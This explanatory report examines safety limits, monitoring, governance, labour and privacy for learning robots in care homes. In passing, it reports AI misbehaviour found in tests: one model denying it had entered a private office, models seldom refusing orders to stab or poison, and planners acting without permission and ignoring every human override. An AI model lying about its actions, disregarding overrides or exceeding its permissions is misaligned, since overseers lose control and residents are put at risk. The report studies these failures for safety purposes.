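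How much these failures matter depends on what they are and whether the robot recovers. Most of the 100 daily mistakes might be poor grips that the robot corrects before they affect anyone, as the surgical robot corrected its own errors. If it corrected 95 of them, the remaining five could be as minor as a towel dropped on the floor or as serious as hot coffee spilled in a resident's lap. A home should therefore ask for separate figures on failed tasks and on harm.

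We can learn little about harm from laboratory trials, since even 300 faultless deliveries can't rule out an error rate of nearly 1%, which would mean almost two errors a day at 200 deliveries a day. The trials also usually don't measure how well people do the same task. Most adults can fold a T-shirt or carry a glass successfully almost every time, so on chores like these a robot's main advantage for now is probably its availability at any hour rather than better decisions.

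Care homes could get better evidence by pooling their records, provided they all counted the same harms and recorded what carers did as carefully as what robots did. Ten homes whose robots each did 200 tasks a day would record 730,000 tasks a year. If robots injured someone once in every 100,000 tasks, the pooled records would include about seven injuries a year, while a single home would probably see one or none.

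## Can limits on a robot hold while it keeps learning?

By the time ten care homes have pooled a year of records, their robots may have retrained fifty times, so most of the records will come from versions no longer in use. A home would therefore want some limits that hold whatever the robot learns. Engineers can build such limits on speed, force and distance, because a separate device can enforce them independently of the robot's learned policy. They have much more trouble with limits on judgement, such as never running a bath too hot for the person getting into it.

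### Keeping a safe distance

Factory robots often share a space with people by slowing down as they approach and stopping before anyone can touch them. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* defines the protective separation distance as the smallest gap from which a robot can still stop before it hits someone. The calculation comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work close to people. In simplified form, it is

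$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + B + M$$

Here v_h is the speed at which the person approaches, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is the time the robot takes to react, t_s is the time it then takes to stop, and B is the distance it covers while braking. M is a margin for outstretched arms and for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

Suppose the care-home robot rolls along the corridor at 1 metre per second while a visitor walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, stops in another 0.3 seconds and covers 0.15 metres while braking, and the margins come to 0.3 metres. The distance is then

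$$1.6 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 1.19 \text{ metres}$$

The visitor's own walking accounts for more than half of this distance. If the robot had to ask a carer whether to stop, and she took one second to answer, the reaction time would rise from 0.1 seconds to 1 second and the distance to 3.53 metres. Most carers would take longer, and few corridors have even that much room to spare. Slowing the robot down works much better. At half the speed, with the same brakes, it needs only 0.79 metres.

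The result depends on how fast people move. According to Bricher and Müller (2025) in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, if a robot cannot measure a person's speed, the specification sets an assumed speed of 1.6 metres per second for anyone more than half a metre away and 2 metres per second for anyone closer. A grandchild running down the corridor at 3 metres per second would reach the robot in the example before it stopped.

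Bricher and Müller used learned models to find people and separate body parts in camera images. This let a robot arm finish its work up to 15% faster than with conventional safety equipment, because the arm slowed only as much as the nearest body part required. But learned models take time to process an image, and at the speeds in the example, every extra tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres to the distance. Bricher and Müller stress that their work is a feasibility study and that nobody has certified the system for safety.

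A robot that always keeps 1.19 metres away can't hand anyone a glass of water. For close work, engineers limit how hard the robot can press or strike, so that contact doesn't injure anyone. But limits meant for factory workers may be too high for a frail care home resident. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, absorbed the specification's rules in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) notes that the standard excludes healthcare robots and service robots that deal with the public. It also excludes places open to the public or to adults who don't work there (ISO, 2025). A care home can use the standard's calculations, but it can't cite the standard as proof that its robot is safe.

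The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". Hartmann and colleagues explain that safety depends on the whole application, not just the robot. An arm that is safe carrying a towel may be dangerous carrying a kettle.

People can use accumulated data to choose a robot's protective distance even if they wouldn't rely on the data to enforce it. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) used cameras to record where people stood around two working factory robots over several shifts. A larger protective zone lets a robot move faster, but passers-by enter it more often and stop the robot. For one robot, the software proposed reducing the distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two sites.

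A safety engineer had to review each proposal before it was applied, and the cameras had no connection to the robots' controls. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that a camera error could spoil the advice but could not make the robot less safe. This holds as long as the engineer checks every proposal against the formula, which may become harder after twenty good proposals in a row. The researchers also failed to recruit any company beyond the first two. The participating firms were reluctant to reopen a safety design that had already passed its tests, because any change required a new risk assessment. This reluctance slows improvement, but it also makes it harder for limits to shift gradually.

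### A monitor that does not learn

A safety monitor, a small program with its own sensors and direct control of the brakes, could enforce the distance on the care-home robot. Many times a second, the learned policy selects a movement, and the monitor calculates whether the robot could still stop in time if it made that movement. If not, the monitor brakes. The monitor's rule is fixed and doesn't depend on how the policy chose the movement, so retraining the policy doesn't change the rule. Carey's stop button, which bypasses the learned policy, works on the same principle.

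The rule's settings need protection too. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard requires safeguards, including checksums, against unauthorised changes to safety settings. A checksum is a short code computed from the settings, so a change in the code shows that the settings have changed.

Retraining can still weaken the protection even if the monitor stays the same. Suppose the monitor misses a person in one of every 10,000 dangerous approaches. If the policy makes one such approach a day, the monitor will miss someone about once in 27 years. But if a new version saves time by driving close to people and makes 50 a day, that becomes about once every 200 days. The home should therefore count how often the monitor steps in and treat a sudden rise as a fault in the new policy, even if nobody gets hurt.

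The monitor must also be fully separate from the policy. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that backup parts may share software, communication links, calibration or a power supply with the parts they back up. If the monitor and the policy use the same camera, a smear of soup on the lens can blind both.

A monitor that can only brake will keep interrupting the robot. Engineers can use a control barrier function to slow it gradually instead. They define a quantity h that is positive when the robot is inside its limit and zero at the limit. The monitor then allows only actions for which

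$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

The constant γ sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining room, h. The robot may use it up quickly when h is large, only slowly as h approaches zero, and not at all when h is zero.

For example, let h be the distance to a resident minus half a metre, and let γ be 1 per second. If the resident is sitting still 1.5 metres away, h is 1 metre and the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At 0.7 metres, h is 0.2 metres and the top speed falls to 0.2 metres per second. If the policy proposes 0.8 metres per second at that distance, the monitor reduces it to 0.2. The robot can keep moving closer to the half-metre limit but never crosses it.

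Now suppose the resident gets up and walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second when they are 1.5 metres apart. Even if the robot stands still, the gap shrinks by 1.6 metres per second. The condition allows only 1 metre per second, so the robot would have to back away at 0.6 metres per second to satisfy it. If there is a wall behind the robot, or its motors can't reverse quickly enough, no available action meets the condition and the guarantee no longer applies.

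This also happened with a real robot arm. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) defines h using the smallest gap predicted during an emergency stop, taking the person's acceleration into account. In a simulation lasting just over four hours, an arm with a conventional speed limiter completed 41 laps of its task. The paper's preferred controller completed 789, because it usually slowed down or moved slightly aside where the conventional one stopped. The preferred controller missed about 7% of its target points.

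On the real arm, however, the distance sometimes fell below the minimum when a person approached fast while the arm was still moving towards them. The controller was already braking or trying to move away, but the motors couldn't reverse at once. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin for such cases. They conclude that their method "mathematically guarantees safety", but their test shows that the guarantee holds only if people move no faster than the arm can respond.

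### Robots that cannot simply stop

A wheeled robot is usually safe standing still, but a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. If a monitor cut its power, it would fall, and a robot 1.7 metres tall could hit anyone within about that distance. Locking its joints mid-step might topple it too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that no response is safe in every situation and that a robot may need to move to whatever state is least risky for its current task.

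According to Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, Digit 5, a humanoid that Agility Robotics unveiled in September, watches for people and then moves out of the way, stops or sits down, depending on what kind of human presence it detects. Once sitting, the robot can't fall far, but sitting down takes time. If it took 1.5 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 2.4 metres in that time, so the robot would have to start while the person was still well out of reach.

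Sitting down could also be the worst response on a staircase or while a resident is leaning on the robot's arm. The monitor would need to track what the robot is doing as well as how far away people are. That would make it a larger program that engineers could check less thoroughly, so the guarantee would be weaker. A care home that replaces its wheeled robot with a humanoid should ask the manufacturer to specify the safe state for each task and provide evidence that the robot can reach it mid-task.

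### Limits that distance cannot express

Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies on humanoid safety and found that most focused on physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity, standards and social or ethical questions.

In the care home that Rachman and colleagues imagine, a resident asks the robot to run her a "nice and toasty" bath. The robot could keep the right distance, speed and force throughout and still scald her. The right temperature depends on the resident, because one that suits most residents could burn someone with numb skin.

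The home can enforce part of this limit physically. It could fit a mixing valve that keeps the water at or below, say, 41°C, whatever the policy learns. Similarly, a lock on a cupboard is more reliable than a rule against opening it. But the valve doesn't settle whether 37°C or 41°C is right for a particular resident, or whether she wants a bath at all.

A capable AI model can explain very well why hot water is dangerous, but that knowledge may not be enough to fill that gap when the model controls a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in words, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30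 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed these situations to expose failures, so the figures don't measure how often a robot would fail in a real home. They do show that a model can pass a written test and still fail when it has to act, so a manufacturer can't establish that a robot is safe by pointing to its model's sensible answers.

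Refusals are also a weak limit. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on a Robocurve test in which three AI models controlling real robot arms received orders to do five hazardous tasks. In 300 trials, the models explicitly refused only 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. The other 278 trials were not necessarily successful acts of harm, because a model that doesn't refuse may still fail to carry out the order, but a household shouldn't rely on such failures for protection.

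### Making a robot ask when several actions are plausible

If a robot's judgement isn't reliable enough, it can ask a person whenever more than one action seems plausible. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide which actions count as plausible. In its system, KnowNo, a language model generated several possible next steps, and the robot asked for help if more than one passed a cut-off.

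To set the cut-off, the care home could collect 99 typical requests and have carers mark the right action for each. For every request, the robot gives each possible action a score between 0 and 1. The home notes the score of the right action each time and sorts these 99 scores from highest to lowest. If it wants the right action to pass the cut-off at least 90% of the time, it uses the score at position

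$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$$

where n is the number of requests, ε is the error rate the home will accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. Say the 90th score is 0.15. From then on, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.15. If only one action is left, the robot performs it, and if several are left, it asks.

If a resident says "nice and toasty", the robot might give 0.52 to a bath at 38°C, 0.31 to 40°C, 0.09 to 41°C and 0.08 to calling a carer. It keeps the first two options and asks which she would like. If she had said "the same as yesterday", it might have given 0.93 to 38°C and started the bath without asking.

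If a new request comes from the same mix as the 99 old ones, the score of its right action is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it passes the cut-off at least 90 times in 100. This guarantee holds even if the robot's scores are poor, though the robot will then keep more actions and ask more often. Whether each question is worth the carer's time is a separate calculation that depends on how often she is wrong.

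But the guarantee covers only the average. Suppose all 40 residents make equally many requests, and the robot always keeps the right action for 36 of them but never keeps it for the other four, who have numb skin. The robot meets the 90% target exactly, yet every mistake affects the same four people. The home could set a separate cut-off for those four, but only if it had enough requests from them.

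One wrong bath in ten would also be far too many. A target of 99.9% requires at least 999 marked requests. With fewer, the robot has to keep every action as an option and ask every time. The right action must also be among those the robot scores, because a cut-off can't add a missing one.

KnowNo's language model worked from a written description of the scene. Newer results from Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that a cut-off set this way may not suit a robot that has to interpret the scene itself. The home should therefore collect its 99 requests with the robot in the room, viewing the actual tub and resident.

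### An ethical governor for robot arms

Another approach is to have a second model judge each task before the robot starts. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, propose such a program for robot arms. It reads a written description of the task and estimates the probability p that the action is unethical. It then computes a risk score:

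$$R = 0.6\,p + 0.2\,(1 - \max(p,\,1-p)) + 0.2\,\mathrm{Var}$$

The second term grows as the model becomes less certain, and the third measures the gap between the two probabilities, p and 1 − p. If R reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose instead of doing the task.

The score depends almost entirely on the estimate, p. As the model becomes more certain, the second term shrinks and the third grows, so together they always contribute between 0.05 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, a task that the model considered 70% likely to be unethical would score just under the threshold and go ahead, even though a home that chose this setting might expect the governor to block anything more likely to be wrong than right.

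The model learned from a public collection of short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. On descriptions outside its training data, it was right about 73% of the time. It missed about a third of the unacceptable actions (419 of 1,285) and wrongly flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones. Its loss on these descriptions, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, roughly tripled during training, which suggests that it was memorising its training examples. The researchers then tested the governor on descriptions of simulated robot-arm tasks, but not on a physical robot. They report that tasks involving potential physical harm consistently received high scores.

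The governor also doesn't measure water temperature. "Run her a bath, nice and toasty" describes a kind act, but whether it is dangerous depends on how hot the water is and how sensitive the resident's skin is. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut present the governor as an addition to physical safety controls and plan to give it cameras and distance sensors. At present it might block an order to hit someone, but it would probably allow a scalding bath.

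### When the robot or the home changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a robot's data and those it now meets. For example, new residents may use different words for a hot bath. The robot's own learning can also cause shift. If it learns to finish its rounds faster, it will reach the last bedrooms earlier and find more people asleep. Residents adapt too, and may give shorter orders once the robot has learned their habits.

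Conformal prediction's guarantee assumes that new requests resemble the old ones, so a shift in the requests undermines it. Suppose the right action passes the cut-off in 90% of requests from existing residents but only 60% of those from newcomers. If newcomers make a fifth of the requests, the overall rate falls to 84%. The drop may not show up in the robot's scores.

Physical limits don't depend on the policy, but they can also fail when conditions change. If a wet floor doubles both the time and the distance the robot needs to stop, the separation distance rises from 1.19 to 1.82 metres. A monitor that still uses 1.19 metres will brake the robot too late, even though it follows its rule. The home should regularly measure the robot's braking with the robot carrying its heaviest load on the home's most slippery floor.

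After each retraining, the home also needs a new cut-off, because the old one was based on the old version's scores. If the new version gives its top-scoring action 0.95 whether or not that action is right, hardly any other action will reach the old cut-off of 0.15, and the robot will almost stop asking. To set the new cut-off, the home has to run the new version on marked requests that were kept out of the training data, which takes some care when a fleet learns from all its logs. If those requests get into the training data, the robot will score unusually well on them, the cut-off will be too high, and the robot will ask too rarely. Collecting 99 fresh requests for every weekly update would mean marking more than 5,000 a year.

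The home could instead adjust the cut-off after every request. It would raise the cut-off slightly each time the right action passed, and lower it by nine times as much each time it didn't. These changes balance only when there are nine successes for every failure, so in the long run the failure rate settles near 10% even if the requests keep changing. But somebody has to find out after each request whether the right action passed. When the robot acts without asking, the home may learn this only from a complaint, and the residents who can't feel the heat are unlikely to complain.

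### What EmbodiedGovBench measures

Most robot tests count completed tasks. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether people can still govern a robot when something changes. It covers seven abilities: using only permitted actions, coping with deteriorating conditions, recovering from failures, following its rules in a new setting, staying within its permissions after an upgrade, responding to human overrides, and keeping a complete record.

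They tested five of these in 125 simulated household scenarios with four robot planners. The first planner only tried to complete the task. The second also estimated whether it could perform each action. The third wrote its own code, and the fourth had extra checks on permissions, changing conditions and software versions, along with a log.

| Result | Task completion only | Estimates its abilities | Writes its own code | Added checks |
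|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions taken without permission | 34% | 5% | 34% | 0% |
| Upgrades detected | 40% | 68% | 40% | 100% |
| Permission violations after an upgrade | 50% | 28% | 47% | 0% |
| Human overrides obeyed | 0% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Tasks completed in all scenarios | 90% | 90% | 88% | 70% |

A buyer who looked only at completed tasks would choose one of the first two planners, neither of which obeyed a single override. The planner with added checks completed 20 percentage points fewer tasks, but nearly half of that gap comes from the override scenarios, in which a person ordered the robot to stop or change what it was doing. A robot that ignores an order to stop will complete more tasks, and the home shouldn't count that as an advantage.

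Even with its checks, the fourth planner scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adapting its plan after an upgrade, although it detected every upgrade. Qin and colleagues gave it checks for much the same things that the benchmark scores, and they wrote the rules that defined a violation. Its high marks therefore show that explicit checks do what their designers intend, but not that they would prevent accidents in a home. The planners that estimated their abilities or wrote code were simplified imitations of earlier systems, so the results may not apply to the originals.

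The benchmark also leaves out changes in behavior that come from learning, which matter most for a learning robot. In its upgrade scenarios, an ability gets a new version number, loses a permission or goes out of use. But a robot that adds yesterday's experience to a memory bank may behave differently today with no new version number for a check to detect. A better test would retrain a robot several times under the same written limits and measure how often it broke them after each round.

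### What can be guaranteed, and what can only be tested

No limit holds unconditionally, but some depend on conditions that the home can inspect, and others depend on the policy itself.

| Limit | What enforces it | What it depends on | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top speed | The motor controller | Settings that the policy can't alter | Still holds |
| Bath water never above 41°C | A mixing valve | A working valve | Still holds |
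| Distance from people | A separate monitor and brakes | Sensors that detect everyone, good brakes, and nobody moving faster than assumed | Still holds, but riskier driving gives it more chances to fail |
| Asking when several actions are plausible | A cut-off from conformal prediction | New requests that resemble the marked ones | Needs a new cut-off, and holds only on average |
| Choosing a bath that suits this resident | The policy's judgement | Tests that resemble real use | Needs testing again |

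Engineers can guarantee the first three limits under stated conditions. The rule about asking has a statistical guarantee, which doesn't protect a resident whose requests differ from everyone else's. For the robot's judgement, the home has only test results, and frequent updates make it hard to collect enough of them. A robot that does 200 tasks a day completes 1,400 in a week. Even if it makes no mistakes, the home can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about one in 470. If the robot retrains every week, each version's record stops at 1,400 tasks.

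If the home updates the robot once a quarter instead, the same calculation gives about one in 6,000. Ten homes that run the same version could together reach one in 60,000. But the robot would improve more slowly, and residents would live with known faults for longer. An urgent fix shouldn't wait three months, so the home could install it at once but limit the new version to towels and corridors until it has its own record with baths.

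## What people who work beside robots gain, lose and want

A care home that updates its robot every quarter may change its carers' jobs every quarter too. If the new version can run baths, somebody has to decide which baths it runs and which the carers still do. The manager or the carers could decide, or the robot could draw up the rota. Carers might resent taking orders from a machine, or be glad to have one less thing to organise.

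### Letting the robot divide the work

In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, first published in 2014, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues tested how people react when a robot assigns their tasks. They recruited 24 people around a university campus. Each participant worked with a robot and a human assistant, played by an experimenter, to build a Lego model from eight kits of parts. The team had to fetch and check each kit before building it. The two people could fetch and build, but the robot could only fetch, and it was slower at this than most people. The rules imitated factory conditions. For example, only one worker could use a station at a time, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

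The researchers timed each participant on every kit and then had the team build the model in three rounds. In one round, the participant decided who did each of the 16 jobs. In another, the participant chose only their own jobs, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the remaining round, the robot assigned everything. The order of the rounds varied from person to person. In every round, the robot's scheduling program set the order of the jobs and signaled to everyone when to start.

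| Who assigned the jobs | Planning | Building | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds | 897 seconds |
| The participant for themselves, the robot for the others | 108 seconds | 564 seconds | 672 seconds |
| The robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds | 550 seconds |

The robot saved an average of 347 seconds compared with a participant who planned for everyone, but 285 of those seconds came from faster planning. Its plans cut building time by only about 11%. Participants tried each way of planning only once, so they might have narrowed the gap with practice.

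After each round, participants answered 21 questions about the robot and the team. At the end, they rated how much they would want to work with the robot again under each arrangement. They were most willing if the robot assigned all the jobs and least willing if they had to plan for the whole team. The researchers had expected people to like choosing their own jobs best. One participant called planning for three workers "a headache". Another disagreed strongly: "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." A few suggested that the robot assign the jobs but let people override it when they were bored or overwhelmed.

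In 2015, Gombolay and colleagues added an experiment in which a human co-worker took the robot's place. The co-worker fetched kits at the robot's slow pace and pretended to plan with pen and paper, while the same program did the planning. Participants felt more liked and understood by the co-worker than earlier participants had felt by the robot. More authority had clearly improved people's opinion of the robot, but giving the co-worker more authority changed participants' answers to only two questions, both about how well or how fast the team had worked.

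When participants chose their own jobs, those working beside the robot took on about 12% more work than the program would have given them, while those beside the human colleague took on about 11% less. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how long their own work will take, and that this bias may be stronger with a robot. They recommend giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team.

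### What ninety minutes with Lego cannot show

That recommendation goes further than the evidence. As Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge, their participants were students and young professionals whose jobs were not at risk from robots, and each attended only one 90-minute session. A carer would follow the robot's rota every working day, and it might decide whether she spent her mornings with residents or doing laundry.

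The experimenters had also told everyone to finish quickly. Participants may have liked the robot's plans because they were fast, or because they spared them a tedious calculation on a blank sheet of paper. Neither reason would mean that they liked being told what to do. A robot that planned badly might have been unpopular even if it had the same authority.

Some later studies found that people prefer to choose. EAPRIL's *Learning task sharing in human robot interaction* describes 25 workers who learned to share tasks with a robot designed to work closely with people. They liked deciding who did what, and felt more competent and in control when they could. The group was small, but they were learning to use the robot in their own workplace.

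*Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared two ways for a person and a robot to complete figures such as a man and a tree. In one, the system assigned seven activities to each of them. In the other, the person chose activities during the task and could give the robot spoken instructions, such as "finish the left figure while I do the right one." All but two participants preferred choosing, and said that it gave them more control and made the robot more predictable. When they could choose, participants completed 8.7 activities on average, about 24% more than an even share. Gombolay's participants had also given themselves extra work when working with a robot.

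These findings conflict less than they seem to. Gombolay's participants most disliked planning for the whole team, whereas people in the later study could pick one part at a time and let the robot adapt to their choices. Choosing also slowed the Lego team down, which would have bothered people trying to work quickly.

People's satisfaction also depends on which part of a job they keep. In *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025), people and a robot shared a physical task that involved controlling position and force. On a scale from −2 to 2, people rated their satisfaction at 0.94 when they controlled the position and the robot controlled the force, but at −0.62 when these roles were reversed. When the robot controlled both, they rated it at 0.52, which was not reliably different from 0.94. Carers might similarly welcome a robot that takes a resident's weight while they guide her into a chair, but dislike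 one that guides her while they lift.

The care home could let carers claim the chores they want, have the robot plan the rest, and allow anyone to swap. It should also check that the carers who choose their own chores aren't taking on too much.

### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

Warehouses give a better idea of what robots do to a job over several years. *Lucy and the chocolate factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2024) compared injuries at Amazon warehouses with and without robots. According to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*, the data covered more than 140 warehouses between 2016 and 2020. Warehouses with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries, defined as those that made the worker miss work, such as a broken bone or a bad fall. They also had 77% more non-severe injuries, such as sprains and strains, which often meant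 lighter duties but no time off.

Robots took over much of the heavy lifting and long walks, which probably explains the first figure. Burtch and colleagues attribute the second at least partly to a faster pace of work. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), an article about the same research, adds that minor injuries rose especially sharply during busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. In online posts, some workers at robotic sites said they had to pick two to three times as many items as workers elsewhere.

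An earlier comparison seems to contradict the fall in severe injuries. OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, which found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, over 54% more than at its other sites. The findings may differ because they define serious injuries differently. If a traditional warehouse had two severe and three minor injuries per 100 workers each year, 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more minor ones would change those figures to 1.2 and 5.3, raising the total from 5 to 6.5. Robots would then look dangerous if the count included people on lighter duties, but safe if it covered only lost workdays. The 2019 comparison also doesn't adjust for other differences between the sites, such as how busy they were.

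In this example, the warehouse has nearly three extra minor injuries for each severe one it avoids. Many workers might accept that trade, but they shouldn't have to, because managers set the pace. In a care home, a robot that lifts residents could protect carers' backs. But if the manager then gives each carer twice as many residents to dress, the carers may strain their wrists and shoulders instead. The home should limit the number of residents per carer when it introduces the robot, and record strains as well as days off.

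Average injury rates can also hide new dangers. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* describes a driverless forklift that killed a worker at a water bottling company, although such forklifts have sensors to detect people in their path.

There is less evidence about skill and discretion. George Mason University's article describes posts in which workers at robotic sites called the job "not physically exhausting" and better than work at older warehouses. But they also found it far more repetitive, so that some burned out and others said they "zone out". These posts, written by people who chose to share their experiences, show that the work can feel monotonous, but not whether workers have lost skills or the freedom to use them. A picker's job also involves less judgement than a carer's, so a carer may have more to lose. If a robot handles every routine bath,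 she could spend her day having good conversations with residents or clearing up the robot's failures, depending on how the home uses the time saved.

### Who agreed to be recorded?

A robot that learns from its work has to record it, and many of the recordings show people. A clip of a robot putting a glass on a bedside table may also show a care-home resident in her nightdress, a carer running late and a visiting grandson. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists informed consent among the principles of AI governance that need reformulating for machines with bodies. Each user of a website can read the terms and click "agree", but a robot's camera records whoever walks past, and perhaps only the care home has signed anything.

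Consent means little unless people understand what they are agreeing to and can refuse without suffering for it. A carer may doubt that she can refuse, because the manager who asks her also decides her shifts. Her answer means more if the care home asks about each use of the robot's recordings separately. The robot needs to see her to avoid running into her, and she can hardly object to that while working beside it. But it doesn't need to keep the images afterwards. The home could let her refuse to have them used for training, and promise all staff never to use them to measure how fast anyone works. Carers could negotiate that promise as a group, so that nobody gets a reputation for being difficult.

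She also needs to be able to change her mind. The home can delete a clip of her, but that doesn't undo the clip's effect on a policy already trained on it, and robots in other homes may be running that policy. A delay between recording and training, perhaps two weeks, would give her time to withdraw the clip. The clips may also teach the robot to do her job, so she could reasonably ask for extra pay or some job security in return, even if she doesn't mind the camera.

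Visitors don't risk losing shifts, but they may never have heard of the robot. A visitor can learn about the cameras from a sign at the entrance, but then the only way to refuse is not to see her mother. Refusing should be easy, for example by asking the robot to leave the room or to store nothing until she goes home. Residents can't go home to avoid the robot, and one with dementia may not follow an explanation of what it records. A relative can speak for her, but if the resident hides her face whenever the robot comes in, the home should treat that as a refusal.

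Individual consent works badly in shared rooms. Suppose ten people are in a care home's lounge, and each independently has a 95% chance of having agreed to let recordings of them be used to train the robot. The chance that all ten have agreed is about 60%. If the home kept recordings only when everyone had agreed, it would lose about 40% of them, even though nearly everyone was willing. It could instead record staff volunteers in the lounge before breakfast, but the robot would learn less about moving among frail residents.

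### When human control means being watched

Human control can make the privacy problem worse. A robot that acts by itself could process its camera images on board and then discard them, but a person who steers it or approves its actions remotely usually needs to see the images.

Makers of home robots still depended on remote human operators in 2026. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reports that the start-up Tau Robotics cleans the homes of selected applicants for $30 an hour. It usually sends two humanoids, each operated by a person at a central site with help from AI. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* cites experts who think wider use of home humanoids will take years.

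The company 1X sells a humanoid robot called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. Fortune reported that NEO did no task on its own in a reporter's test in 2025. In July, Mielnik (2026) wrote in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that NEO was due in American homes at the end of the year and that operators would control it at first. In October, the Russian article *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) described NEO as already on sale but run by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

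1X offers owners some privacy protection. The Jerusalem Post reports that they use an app to decide when an operator may take over, and that they can put rooms off limits and have people blurred. Customers can also opt out of helping to improve NEO, according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. But an operator steering the robot through the kitchen can still see the room, even if the customer has opted out. Ynetnews' *NEO* reports that early buyers must agree to let company staff see inside their homes, and quotes 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich: "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product."

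The owner controls these settings, which doesn't help a babysitter or a guest. In a care home, the owner would be the company that runs it, so residents would need their own controls. Restricting today's operators also doesn't limit who might see stored information later. 1X's *Privacy Policy* lets the company share information with the authorities when it believes in good faith that this is necessary or appropriate, and with a buyer if the business is sold. So far, these are mostly risks rather than known harms. When 1X began taking orders, the OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025) listed the cameras, microphones and remote operation as a hazard, but noted that nobody had reported actual harm.

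A more autonomous robot could still record a home even if no human operated it. In AAP's *1X Unveils Paradigm Shift In Humanoid AI*, a press release, 1X says that NEO will improve with data it collects itself, because relying on human operators limits how fast data can be collected. A household might then have no stranger watching live but more footage in storage, and people might still review some of it to judge whether the robot had succeeded.

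An opinion article in The Robot Report describes a scenario in which remote workers operate humanoid robots in eldercare facilities. This might work in a corridor or linen cupboard, where an operator would mostly see walls and towels. An operator could check on a resident in the bath, but she would be naked in front of a stranger. Blurring her image would protect her privacy but could hide the reddening skin that shows the water is too hot. The home should therefore have a carer she knows check the bath in person, and delay the bath if none is free.

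### Giving the people exposed a say

Carers, residents and visitors who can't easily refuse the robot individually could still help decide what it may do. They suffer the injuries and appear in the recordings, and they know things that designers don't. A carer may know which resident never complains about hot water, and warehouse workers presumably felt their strains long before anyone analysed the injury records.

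One objection to letting workers set limits on robots is that they know too little about robots to set sensible ones. In *Robotic capabilities framework*, Ianniello, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2025) accept that workers often know little about robotics, and try to make up for it with a shared vocabulary. It describes what a robot can do, rather than how its parts work, so that a group can discuss which parts of a job should stay with people. The framework came out of a project with an aviation organisation whose skilled workers do heavy metalwork and assembly. Over about four months, engineers, designers and practitioners compared their ideas of what a robot is and agreed on common terms. Roboticists then used these terms to describe existing robots, and students used them in a design workshop.

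The trials suggest that people from different fields can use the vocabulary, but they didn't include the workers it was meant to help. The students were already working on projects related to robotics, so a mechanic or a carer might find the terms much harder to use. A carer might also need words for things other than a robot's abilities, such as which residents hate being touched from behind.

Lack of technical knowledge matters more for some decisions than for others. A resident can say that she doesn't want to be filmed in the bath without understanding how the robot learns, but she needs an engineer to tell her how far it travels before it stops. The home could let residents and carers try the robot for a few weeks before they settle its limits, because even experts can be wrong about what people will like. Gombolay and colleagues expected their participants to want a share of the planning,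 but most wanted the robot to do it.

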